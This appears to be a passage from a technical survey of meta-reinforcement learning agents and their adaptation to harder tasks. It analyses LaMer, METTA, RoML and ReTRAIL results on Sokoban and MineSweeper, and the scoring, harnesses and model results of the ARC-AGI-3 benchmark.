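AdA relied on a large transformer for its memory. A plain recurrent network, the kind that had been nearly optimal on two-option bandits, couldn't adapt in XLand. The choice of training tasks mattered too. Most random tasks were too easy or too hard to teach the agent much, so the researchers filtered them. One method kept an archive of tasks on which the agent seemed to have the most room to improve, judged only by its last attempt. AdA therefore learned its prior from the selected tasks, which could differ greatly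 from those the program would generate at random.

AdA's results show that broad training can prepare an agent for many tasks it has never seen. But the held-out tasks used the same kinds of objects and rules as the training tasks, and the test didn't increase difficulty step by step from the training level.

### Giving hard tasks more weight

Even when hard tasks are part of training, an agent can perform poorly on them if they are rare. Suppose 90% of boards are easy and 10% are hard. One agent solves 95% of the easy boards and 5% of the hard ones, for an average of 86%. Another solves 88% of the easy boards and 50% of the hard ones, for an average of 84.2%. Standard meta-RL optimizes the average, so it favors the first agent.

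Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues (2023), in *Train Hard, Fight Easy*, replaced the average over all tasks with the average over the worst share $\alpha$ of them:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = \mathbb{E}\left[V_\tau \mid V_\tau \leq q_\alpha\right].$$

Here $V_\tau$ is the agent's expected return on task $\tau$, and $q_\alpha$ is the return that separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ of tasks from the rest. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the first agent in the example scores 5% and the second 50%. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives the ordinary average.

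In ordinary reinforcement learning, focusing on the worst attempts can bias the estimated gradient, because any change to the agent also changes how often those attempts occur. Greenberg and colleagues prove that focusing on the worst tasks in meta-reinforcement learning avoids this bias, because the agent can't change how often a task comes up.

The simplest method trains only on the worst tasks in each batch, so it throws away 90% of the data when $\alpha = 0.1$. A second method, RoML, avoids this by learning which tasks tend to give low returns and picking them more often. Both methods improved results on the worst tasks in a navigation problem. The simple method failed to learn in several simulations of continuous control, where actions are quantities such as forces. In those simulations, RoML consistently did better on the worst tasks than the standard method. RoML also raised the overall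 average in some experiments.

RoML can give more weight only to tasks that occur in training, so it can't help an agent with eight-drawer cabinets if the agent never sees one there. The method could also make training worse when rewards are pass-or-fail, because boards that the agent never solves have the lowest returns but give it nothing to learn from. AdA's filters avoided this by leaving out tasks that were too hard. For a language agent, the most useful boards to favour are probably those it solves only occasionally.

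### Memory that keeps learning during a test

In October 2026, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026), in *METTA*, combined memory with gradient updates. Within an attempt, the agent's memory is itself a small model, whose weights $\mathcal{M}$ change after every step:

$$\mathcal{M}_t = \mathcal{M}_{t-1} - \eta_t \nabla_{\mathcal{M}}\, \tfrac{1}{2}\left\| f_{\mathcal{M}}(k_t) - v_t \right\|^2.$$

Here $k_t$ and $v_t$ are two encodings of the agent's latest experience, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The update makes the memory model $f_{\mathcal{M}}$ better at predicting $v_t$ from $k_t$. The agent stores a summary at the end of each attempt and can use all the earlier summaries in later attempts.

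MAML updates a model to increase reward, whereas METTA updates its memory to reduce its prediction error. Reward affects METTA's updates only as part of the experience that the memory encodes. The weights that produce the encodings stay fixed after training, so what the memory learns to predict still depends on the training tasks.

Najar and colleagues tested METTA on Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. After training on 10 or 45 families of task, the agent succeeded more than half the time on families it had never seen, up to about 40 percentage points ahead of other methods. In the ten-family version, performance hardly changed when the researchers switched off the gradient updates, so the agent's lead there must have come mainly from something else in the design. The agent could see the goal's coordinates, which left it little to discover.

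The updates mattered much more in PointMaze, where the agent receives a reward only when it reaches a hidden goal. Switching the updates off caused a large drop in success. The table compares METTA's exploration with that of two transformer-based agents. An overlap of 1 means consecutive attempts covered exactly the same ground.

| Agent | Share of maze visited | Overlap between consecutive attempts | Average steps per attempt |
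|---|---|---|---|
| METTA | 45% | 0.79 | 195 |
| ECET | 25% | 0.94 | 427 |
| TrMRL | 33% | 1.00 | 373 |

TrMRL kept retracing the same route through the maze. METTA also repeated much of its route, but it explored more of the maze and needed about half as many steps. In another task, pushing an object to a hidden goal, METTA did better with updates from the first attempt, and without them it still hadn't caught up after 25 attempts.

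These results support updating memory during a test when the agent has to search for information. They don't show how METTA performs as tasks get harder, because the new Meta-World families weren't graded as harder versions of the old ones.

### What pretrained language knowledge changes

Most of these agents started with no knowledge of the world. A language model's prior also reflects its pretraining, so it doesn't have to treat everything missing from its reinforcement learning as impossible. It has probably read about cabinets with eight drawers and MineSweeper boards with ten mines. The prompt can also specify what has changed, such as that a board now has five mines, so the agent doesn't need to discover this by failing.

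In *From Trajectories to Instructions*, Singla, Natarajan and Diddigi (2026) modify MAML so that a written instruction, rather than a set of practice attempts, determines how an agent's weights change for a new task. In their method, LA-MAML, a pretrained language model encodes the instruction, and a small network turns the encoding into changes to the weights. In seven BabyAI environments, the agent learned to finish tasks in fewer steps than one trained with MAML. Training was also faster, taking about 10 seconds per round instead of 25 in a door-opening environment.

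LA-MAML's adjustment depends only on the instruction, so a failed attempt doesn't change the agent's next one. This works when the instruction contains what the agent needs. But a language agent still has to search for facts that neither its pretraining nor its prompt can supply, such as which drawer holds the key it was told to find.

Reinforcement learning can also narrow a language agent's behaviour even when its knowledge is broader. A model might explain that it should check all eight drawers, yet keep opening only the four that were rewarded in training. The number of attempts allowed in training also shapes behaviour, since an agent trained with three attempts is rewarded for searches that succeed within three.

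The Bayes-adaptive argument is less useful for Sokoban, where failures come from poor planning rather than hidden facts. An agent can have a prior that includes four-box boards and still be unable to plan for four boxes.

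## Whether learned adaptation holds up on harder instances

LaMer's agent learned to use its failed attempts by training on six-by-six boards with two boxes or three mines. Jiang and colleagues then tested it on harder boards, with up to five boxes or six mines, alongside an agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. Both agents did worse with more boxes or mines, but LaMer's agent stayed ahead at every setting, by about 10 percentage points with five boxes and 5 points with six mines.

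LaMer is therefore the better agent at each difficulty, but an agent can lead at every difficulty and still decline faster as tasks get harder. If the gap in points stays the same, both agents have lost the same number of points. Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the "consistent gap" that LaMer generalises better to harder tasks.

### How the lead changed

The chart of these results has no printed scores, and its axis label doesn't include the number of attempts counted. The chart most likely shows success within three attempts, the main measure in the rest of the paper. It can't show the first attempt alone, because LaMer trailed on the first attempt with three mines but leads at every setting in the chart. The ordinary agent probably had no memory of earlier attempts, as in the main experiments.

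The change in LaMer's lead is a difference of differences:

$$\Delta = (L_{\text{hard}} - O_{\text{hard}}) - (L_{\text{train}} - O_{\text{train}}).$$

Here $L$ is LaMer's success rate and $O$ is the ordinary agent's, each measured at the hardest setting and at the training level. If $\Delta$ is negative, LaMer lost more points than the ordinary agent. The table gives $\Delta$ for the most likely reading of the chart and for two other readings.

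| What the chart may show | Sokoban lead, two boxes | Change by five boxes | MineSweeper lead, three mines | Change by six mines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success within three attempts | 11.8 | −1.8 | 19.3 | −14.3 |
| Success within two attempts | 8.4 | +1.6 | 11.5 | −6.5 |
| Within three attempts, with memory for both agents | 8.0 | +2.0 | 14.0 | −9.0 |

LaMer's lead barely changes on harder Sokoban instances under any interpretation of the results. In MineSweeper, the lead shrinks under every interpretation, and under the most likely one it falls by about three-quarters.

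Chance could explain some of this. If each setting used 512 boards, the number that fits the scores at the training level, sampling error could move $\Delta$ by about 8 points either way. The change in Sokoban is well within that range, but the 14-point fall in MineSweeper is outside it. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, which could be larger.

### Points, proportions and the floor

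A lead measured in percentage points has to shrink as both agents' success rates approach zero. If LaMer solved 5% of the six-mine boards, its lead could be at most 5 points. Another measure is the share of its training-level success that each agent kept. That share depends on the scores at the hardest setting, so the next table uses two possible values for each game, keeping LaMer's lead at 10 points in Sokoban and 5 in MineSweeper.

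| Game | Ordinary agent, hardest setting (assumed) | LaMer, hardest setting | Share kept by ordinary agent | Share kept by LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 10% | 20% | 23% | 36% |
| Sokoban | 20% | 30% | 45% | 54% |
| MineSweeper | 5% | 10% | 9% | 13% |
| MineSweeper | 20% | 25% | 36% | 34% |

In Sokoban, LaMer kept a larger share of its success rate on easier boards than the ordinary agent did, unless the ordinary agent still solved more than about 37% of the five-box boards. A fall from 44.1% to 37% would be small for three extra boxes. In MineSweeper, LaMer kept the larger share only if the ordinary agent solved fewer than about 14% of the six-mine boards.

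A third option is to compare odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, as the Rasch model does. LaMer's odds of solving a three-mine board are about 2.4 times the ordinary agent's. With a 5-point lead at six mines, the ratio would exceed 2.4 only if the ordinary agent solved fewer than about 4% of boards.

In the version of the paper submitted for review, the chart's axis runs down to zero for MineSweeper but stops above zero for Sokoban. The MineSweeper scores may therefore have ended up close to zero, though the axis range is weak evidence. In Sokoban, LaMer declines about as fast as the ordinary agent or more slowly, depending on the scale. In MineSweeper, it declines faster than the ordinary agent in points, but it could decline faster or more slowly on the other two scales.

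These results don't show how much LaMer still learns from its failures on harder boards. With two boxes, its lead on the first attempt was only 0.8 points, so nearly all of its final lead came from later attempts. With five boxes, the chart doesn't show how much of the 10-point lead came from better planning on the first attempt, useful reflections, or trying more varied plans.

The smaller lead in MineSweeper also doesn't necessarily mean that LaMer got worse at learning from failure, because hitting two mines reveals a smaller share of them on a harder board. An agent that has hit two mines and remembers both starts its third attempt with four still unknown on a six-mine board, compared with one on a three-mine board.

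### Unfamiliar tasks and altered environments

Jiang and colleagues also tested LaMer on the two ALFWorld task types they had held out of training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Task | In training | Ordinary agent | LaMer | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place an object | yes | 95.5 | 97.7 | 2.2 |
| Examine under a lamp | yes | 83.0 | 100.0 | 17.0 |
| Clean and place | yes | 67.9 | 90.2 | 22.3 |
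| Heat and place | yes | 86.6 | 89.5 | 2.9 |
| Cool and place | no | 58.1 | 81.0 | 22.9 |
| Place two objects | no | 36.0 | 50.2 | 14.2 |

LaMer's average lead was 11.1 points on the four familiar types and 18.6 on the two new ones, but the leads on familiar types vary so much that neither new one stands out. Comparing similar tasks is more informative. From heating to cooling, the ordinary agent's success fell by 28.5 points and LaMer's by 8.5. From placing one object to placing two, the falls were 59.5 and 47.5 points. Here the scale has a ceiling, the reverse of the problem in MineSweeper. The ordinary agent already placed one object 95.5% of the time, so LaMer could not have led by more than 4.5 points there, and its lead had much more room to grow on a harder task.

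Cooling an object is a new goal about as difficult as heating one. The agent has to use a fridge instead of a microwave, but it searches the same kind of room with much the same commands and learns about as much from a failed attempt. Adding mines keeps the goal and rules the same, but the agent learns a smaller part of what it needs to know from each failure. An agent could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other. Placing two objects changes both the goal and the difficulty. Jiang and colleagues also give only one score for each task type, so the results don't show whether LaMer did better on its first attempt or recovered more often afterwards.

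Yang and colleagues ran a wider range of tests on MAGE, which they trained to improve from one attempt to the next. In Sokoban, they trained it on boards with two boxes, and it solved 91.4% of one-box boards, 77.3% of two-box boards and 46.1% of three-box boards. The drop from two boxes to three was about twice the drop from one to two. They report that MAGE also beat GiGPO on the one-box and three-box boards but don't state the margins, so it's unclear which agent's success rate fell faster as boxes were added.

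The step limit may have caused part of the drop. The agent had seven turns of three moves each, for a total of 21 moves, and the settings allowed boards whose solutions took up to 21 moves. An extra box would usually make solutions longer, and if the same limits applied to the three-box boards, the agent could not waste any moves on those with the longest solutions.

On the altered version of WebShop, MAGE's success rate fell from 100% to 96.1% and GiGPO's from 79.7% to 68.8%, so MAGE's lead grew from 20.3 to 27.3 points. Yang and colleagues don't explain how they altered the requests or the shop. The only difference they list is a higher prompt limit, 10,240 tokens instead of 8,192, which suggests longer pages or histories. MAGE also fell from 91.4% to 78.9% on ALFWorld's standard out-of-distribution set, which keeps the types of task from training but uses new rooms with things in different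 places.

For these three environments, Yang and colleagues report MAGE's improvement over successive attempts only at the training difficulty. They also report it for a harder version of Tic-Tac-Toe, where the opponent runs 1,000 simulated games before each move instead of 100. Winning was almost impossible, but MAGE's share of draws rose from 81.2% on the first attempt to 100% on the last. This looks like adaptation to a stronger opponent, but there was no version without memory for comparison, and Tic-Tac-Toe is small enough that an agent may only need to remember one safe line of play.

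### The objection to using larger versions of the training games

*Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* tests ORBIT only on new games, Maze and Mastermind. It avoids tests like LaMer's harder boards because, it argues, success on variants of a trained game, such as Minesweeper on a larger board or Wordle with longer words, usually saturates quickly. High scores then make it hard to tell whether an agent is adapting or has memorised how the environment works.

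Results on harder boards contradict the claim about saturation. LaMer's success falls as boxes and mines are added, and MAGE solves fewer than half of the three-box boards. *CAST* (2026), which uses game-solving programs to give an agent feedback on each turn during training, found a similar drop. Its 4B agent averaged 62.1% success at the difficulties it had trained on and 28.4% at new ones, across Sokoban, Minesweeper and the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour. In Minesweeper, its average at the new difficulties was only 11.0%. These figures are averaged over four attempts, so they measure success on a single try and leave plenty of room for improvement on later ones.

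Saturation may still occur if the changes are small or the models are stronger. Experimenters can then raise the difficulty until first attempts often fail.

Memorisation is hard to rule out because success within three attempts counts both rules learned in training and anything the agent learns from its failures. For example, an agent that learned in training never to push a box into a corner will do better on every Sokoban board, including on its first attempt at one with five boxes. Comparing LaMer with an ordinary agent trained on the same game helps, because both had a chance to learn such rules, but LaMer may have learned them better. With Llama 3.1 8B, most of LaMer's lead in two-box Sokoban was already present on the first attempt.

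Testing on new games reduces the advantage of knowing the environment, and ORBIT's results in Mastermind are good evidence of adaptation. But ORBIT played Maze and Mastermind at only one difficulty each, so its results can't show whether adaptation weakens as a game gets harder. Making the new games harder in steps would test this while still limiting the advantage of familiarity. Mastermind has 120 possible codes when the code is three different digits. It would have 360 with four different digits, and 1,680 if those four digits could run from 1 to 8. The agent would not have practised any of these versions, and it would have to rule out more possibilities in each.

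### Later tests on harder boards

The closest later test comes from Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Travel Back To Move Forward*. Their agent, ReTRAIL, can rewind the game to an earlier state when a line of play seems unpromising, keeping a note on what it learned. To train the notes, the method compares progress along the new path with progress along the abandoned one:

$$r^{\text{ref}} = v^{+} - v^{-}.$$

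Here $v^{+}$ is the progress after rewinding and $v^{-}$ is the progress on the abandoned path, both measured from the state the agent returned to. The note's reward increases with how much the new path improves on the old one, even if the agent never finishes the task. As with LaMer's credit for later successes, some of that improvement may be due to luck.

At the standard MineSweeper difficulty, ReTRAIL solved 95.3% of boards with up to three tries, compared with 70.8% for the strongest other method. At the hardest setting, the scores were 63.9% and 45.3%. ReTRAIL's lead shrank from 24.5 to 18.6 points, but as with LaMer, the better agent didn't lose a larger share of its success. ReTRAIL kept about 67% and the strongest rival about 64%, assuming that the same method was strongest at both levels. In Sokoban, ReTRAIL led by 55.2% to 45.5% at the hardest setting.

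Ye and colleagues also measured how much each agent gained in MineSweeper between its first and fourth attempts. ReTRAIL gained 34.3 points, LaMer 16.3, and GiGPO, which uses ordinary reinforcement learning, 10.8. In the original experiment, LaMer gained 30.3 points by its third attempt and GiGPO only 3.1. LaMer's advantage over GiGPO therefore fell from about 27 points to less than 6.

The different protocol could explain much of this. Ye and colleagues let every method use rewinding and reflection, whereas GiGPO had no memory in the original comparison. They also capped each trial at 60 calls to the model, including those for reflection. On harder boards, an agent that runs out of calls can look worse at adapting than it is.

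In *RetroAgent*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on three-mine boards and tested it on boards with up to five mines. They describe its decline in performance as graceful, and its lead over LaMer on the harder boards grew with the number of attempts. After each training attempt, the agent estimates how much of the task it completed. A failed attempt can earn extra reward if that estimate exceeds the agent's best average success so far on that instance. The agent also writes and stores a lesson from each attempt, and looks up relevant lessons on later tasks.

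This makes it harder to tell whether a lead that grows over attempts comes from learning about the current board or from trying a different piece of general advice each time.

Both later studies introduce an agent that outperforms LaMer, so neither is an independent replication. They add to the evidence that training on linked attempts or reflections can give agents an advantage on instances harder than those they trained on, but they don't settle whether such agents' adaptation declines more slowly as instances get harder.

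### A decisive experiment

For a decisive test, an experimenter would train some agents with LaMer and others with ordinary reinforcement learning, starting from the same model and using the same amount of compute. Each method would need at least five training runs. The experimenter would then test every agent on Sokoban boards with two to five boxes and MineSweeper boards with three to six mines. A solver would check that every Sokoban board can be solved comfortably within the step limit.

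Both kinds of agent would play under three conditions: no memory, their own notes, and notes from another board. MineSweeper would add a fourth, in which the harness blocks every cell where the agent has already hit a mine. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) shows that comparisons on this scale are practical. It compared 14 ways of adapting with a version without memory, using the same 109 tasks in five different orders. The tasks came from four environments, including software repair and database work, and the best use of memory raised average success from 28.8% to 49.4%. The agent in that experiment carried experience from one task to the next, so measuring the adaptation gain used here would require repeated attempts at each task.

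The number of attempts matters most on harder boards. Suppose a MineSweeper agent has a 76% chance of avoiding each mine it doesn't know about. This gives it a 44% chance of solving a three-mine board on the first attempt, the same as LaMer's. Suppose also that, with memory, it never hits the same mine twice. The table shows how often it would succeed.

| Mines | Attempts | With memory | Independent attempts | Adaptation gain |
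|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 94% | 83% | 12 points |
| 3 | 7 | 100% | 98% | 2 points |
| 6 | 3 | 60% | 48% | 12 points |
| 6 | 7 | 100% | 78% | 22 points |

After three attempts, memory helps about equally on both boards. After seven, it adds almost nothing on the easier board and 22 points on the harder one. Real agents would do worse, since crowded boards also make each mine harder to avoid, but the example shows why stopping at three attempts could hide most of the benefit of memory on harder boards. Since each failure reveals one more mine, an agent with perfect recall needs at most seven attempts at a six-mine board, so ten would leave some margin.

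LaMer trained with at most three attempts, so the test would also show whether its way of learning still works beyond three. The existing evidence is mixed. *Training Language Agents to Learn from Experience* (2026) trained a model to improve an agent's prompt after each round of experience. Its training covered only the first four rounds, but results kept improving in later rounds.

*Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the opposite in two simulated control tasks, using agents that don't work with language. Their training covered about 20 attempts at a time. In one task, the average return per attempt fell from 0.642 at attempt 20 to 0.339 at attempt 100. In the other, it fell from 0.911 to 0.039 by attempt 50. Returns fell even though the agents never received a longer history than in training. Cutting a language agent's notes to their usual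 length may therefore not be enough to keep it working over a long trial.

The main result would be the change in each agent's adaptation gain from the training level to a harder one. If $A_k$ is the gain after $k$ attempts, the comparison is

$$D_k = \left[A_k^{L}(\text{hard}) - A_k^{L}(\text{train})\right] - \left[A_k^{O}(\text{hard}) - A_k^{O}(\text{train})\right],$$

where $L$ again stands for LaMer and $O$ for the ordinary agent. A positive value means that LaMer's adaptation holds up better. A better first attempt doesn't count as a gain in itself. The floor can still distort the result, so the experimenter should also report first-attempt success and, among the boards that each agent failed at first, the share it solved later.

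This comparison needs many boards because it combines eight success rates. With 500 separate boards for each rate, the standard error could be as high as 6.3 points, too large to detect a 5-point difference. With 5,000, it would be at most 2 points. Using the same boards in every condition should reduce it further. Extra boards can't replace extra training runs, because a run that trained unusually well by chance would score well however many boards were used.

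Several outcomes are possible, and they would have different explanations.

| Result for LaMer on harder boards | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It leads on the first attempt, but memory adds little | It became a better player, and its skill at learning from failure didn't carry over |
| Its own notes help no more than notes from another board | It benefits from general advice or from varying its plan |
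| The gain is small after three attempts and then keeps growing | It still adapts, but harder boards take more attempts |
| The gain stops growing after the third attempt | It learned a routine suited to three attempts |

Part of this experiment would require no new training. Jiang and colleagues have published their code and have already tested GiGPO with and without memory at the training difficulty. The remaining tests would run their trained LaMer agent without memory at that difficulty, and both agents with and without memory on the harder boards. The results would give the first estimate of LaMer's adaptation gain at each difficulty, although only for a single training run.

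## Games whose levels grow harder

An agent that retries a MineSweeper board can use anything it remembers, including the positions of individual mines. But in a game with levels, each level has a new layout, so exact positions and recorded moves stop being useful. The rules carry over, but later levels tend to add new ones, and the agent has to work out how the old and new rules combine.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, used code to handle the increasingly hard levels of a maze game called tu93. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it first wrote a program to find its way through the maze. It then added a program with rules for combat, another that modelled moving patrols, and a fourth that checked its predictions against what happened on screen.

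A model can also carry a wrong rule from one level to the next. In the game ka59, Claude Opus 4.7 solved the first level in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character. The mistake didn't matter on that level, but the second level required matching shapes and pushing them. The model kept clicking on targets to fill them and never recovered. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found several runs in which a model solved a level without learning the game. Replaying the first level of ka59 would not have exposed the mistake, because the same clicks would have worked again.

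### Games without instructions

Both games belong to ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the player what the controls do or how to win.

In *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the first level of each game is a tutorial that random play can occasionally solve. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers avoided games that only scale up a single mechanic, such as by adding boxes in Sokoban, so a later level is partly a harder instance and partly a new task.

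The Foundation published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test companies' models over the internet, and keeps the remaining 55 fully private for its competition. The two private sets are harder than the public one and share few of its mechanics.

To calibrate the games, the Foundation paid members of the public in San Francisco to play them without instructions. About ten people tried each game once, and a game qualified only if at least two of them finished it. The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games means that every game met this standard, but ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that only 145 of 342 plays of the public games, or 42%, reached the end.

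### Practice and difficulty

As a player moves through a game, practice makes success more likely, but rising difficulty makes it less likely. In the Rasch model, success depends on ability minus difficulty, so these effects cancel out when both rise by the same amount. In the table, ability starts one unit above difficulty. Learning adds half a unit of ability per level, and harder levels add half a unit of difficulty.

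| Agent and game | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns, levels get harder | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Doesn't learn, levels get harder | 73% | 62% | 50% | 38% | 27% | 18% |
| Learns, levels stay equally hard | 73% | 82% | 88% | 92% | 95% | 97% |
| Doesn't learn, levels stay equally hard | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |

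The first and last rows are identical, so a flat curve can't show whether the agent is learning. An experimenter could find out by starting some agents on level four and comparing them with agents that had played the first three levels. Giving a third group notes from a different game would show how much of the benefit came from this game's rules.

Dropouts can also flatten a curve, because only players who finish a level reach the next. In lf52, a public game with ten levels, three of the 11 human players completed at most one level, and the other eight completed at least nine. Nobody got stuck on levels three through nine, perhaps because players improved as fast as the levels got harder, or because the eight were better players from the start.

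### Scoring by the number of actions

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people needed. Only actions that affect the game count, so an agent can think for as long as it likes between moves. If $h_l$ is the human baseline for level $l$ and $a_l$ is the agent's count, the agent's score for completing that level is

$$S_l = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2.$$

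An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A level it doesn't complete scores zero. For a game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, the score is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\; \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right).$$

Each level's weight is its number, so in a six-level game the first level counts for 1/21 of the score and the last for 6/21. The first term is a cap that stops very efficient play on early levels from making up for levels the agent never finished. The overall result is the average across games.

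In ka59, completing the first level adds little to the score. The game has seven levels, so the first is worth 1/28 of the score, or about 3.6%, when completed at baseline efficiency. Claude Opus 4.7 completed it in 37 actions and scored 2.04%, which implies a baseline of about 28 actions.

The original rules compared agents with the second-best human player on each level and capped a level's score at 100%. In April 2026, ARC Prize replaced the second-best player with the median one and raised the cap to 115%. Under the old rules, one lucky run could set the baseline, and a player who fell below the baseline on a single level couldn't make up for it elsewhere. The change raised scores by about half a point. The printed formula allows a level score of up to 132%, above the stated cap, because it squares 1.15.

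The baseline for level six comes from people who had already played levels one to five. If an agent's scores stay flat across levels, its action counts are rising and falling with those players' counts. Flat scores therefore don't show how much the agent or the players have learned.

The overall score also combines two kinds of failure: using too many actions and not completing levels. An agent that finished every level with 26% more actions than the baseline would score about 63%, and so would one that played 63% of the games perfectly and completed no levels in the rest. ARC Prize reports that leading models are closer to the second case, usually playing a game about as efficiently as people do once they understand it.

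To save money, the testers stop an agent when it has used five times the baseline number of actions on a level. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the effect on scores negligible, since a level finished that slowly earns at most 4%. This is true of the level itself, but an agent stopped on level two of a six-level game also loses the chance to play the last four levels, which carry 86% of the weight. The limit could therefore understate the ability of agents that learn slowly but would have played well later.

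### From below 1% to 100%

At launch, the best of four frontier models scored 0.50%. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that a model chooses to write. It scored 99.9% with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure.

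TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that by 18 November the updated GPT-6.2 Astra had become the first model to reach 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The last three rows of the table show the scores that the Foundation released on 4 December, as given in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026).

| Model | Month reported | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
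|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | not tested |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | not tested |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | no score given |

The scores up to September are for the semi-private games, and the December scores presumably are too, because the official leaderboard excludes the public set. Which model leads depends on the harness. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with the Standard harness, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra.

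Scores on the public games should be compared separately because those games are easier. With the same official harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public set and 7.8% on the semi-private one. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported 99%. This came two months before GPT-6 Astra's 99.9%, but on the public games. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test them and plan with them. They also used a second model to rerun every game that scored below 80 and kept the better result.

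The Foundation also runs a separate competition, in which agents must run on limited hardware without internet access. Tufa Labs won with 72.56%, according to Faisal, and nobody claimed the $700,000 that ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offers to the first eligible agent to score 100%.

Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry, built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short runs of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when its context fills up. It does not update its weights in response to the test games. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, which is higher than the winning score, but the two scores probably come from different sets of hidden games.

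### What the harness lets an agent remember

GPT-5.6 Sol's low score in July puzzled OpenAI, because the model had already finished commercial games such as Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traced much of the problem to two features of the official harness. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and the brief notes beside them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn.

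The second was that the harness dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so at one character per cell the window holds at most about 42 frames. Claude Opus 4.7 needed 37 actions for the first level of ka59. At that pace, the record of level one starts to disappear early in level two, when the agent needs the rules it learned in level one.

OpenAI built a harness that kept the reasoning and swapped the cut-off for compaction, which replaces older material with a summary. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the same measure.

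The change was greatest in a six-level public game that OpenAI chose for a demonstration. No frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six once the agent could remember more. The model's weights had not changed, so neither the difficulty of level two nor a limit on the model's reasoning can fully explain why the official results show success on level one and none after it.

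This doesn't show that memory explains every collapse. Even with the new harness, the model averaged well below 100%. OpenAI also changed both settings together and gives no separate scores, so the effect of each is unknown.

A team at Duke University built a harness that lets a model search its past observations with code. Earlier tests with Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that the harness's effect varies greatly between games. In a variant of the game tr87, the harness raised the model's score from 0% to 97.1%. In bp35, the model scored 0% with and without it.

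*ARC-AGI-3* argues from these results that success with a specially built harness doesn't carry over to unseen games. Yet the researchers had designed their harnesses around three other games, so one harness did carry over to at least one new game, tr87. The stronger objection to such harnesses is that a designer can build in knowledge of the games, and the score then partly measures the designer's skill. This objection applies less to OpenAI's two settings, which the company also uses in its ordinary products.

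### The case for visible notes

The Foundation replies that a general agent should manage with notes it writes for itself. The Standard harness provides all the information needed to solve a game and leaves the choice of what to keep to the model. The model can keep a rule from disappearing with the old messages by writing it again in a later reply. Every company's models also use the same interface, which makes comparisons fairer.

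GPT-6 Astra's results somewhat support this argument. Its notes used a compact shorthand to record object positions, control coordinates and the order of planned moves. With these notes, it did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol had with the official harness. Notes also have advantages of their own. LaMer's much smaller agent did better with short reflections than with full records of its attempts.

Even so, the Standard harness tests both how well a model learns a game and how well its notes replace the reasoning it loses between moves. Human testers had no notepad, but nothing erased their thoughts between moves. The Provider Adapter is closer to their situation in this respect. With this adapter, GPT-6 Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

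At that same setting, it scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. The 99.9% came from a lower setting. Across all settings, scores ranged from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter and from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness. The lowest Standard score came from low reasoning effort, and turning reasoning off doubled it to 35.2%. One possible explanation is that the harness discards private reasoning but keeps the visible reply, where a model without private reasoning works things out.

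ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both harnesses. The gap between the results roughly measures how much a model's performance drops when it has to rely on its notes.

### Adaptation without a known training level

The companies haven't disclosed what these models were trained on. The training data may have included many small puzzle games, some of them like those in ARC-AGI-3, or only a few. Without knowing the training level, nobody can tell how much harder the test games are than the training tasks or calculate the recovered share.

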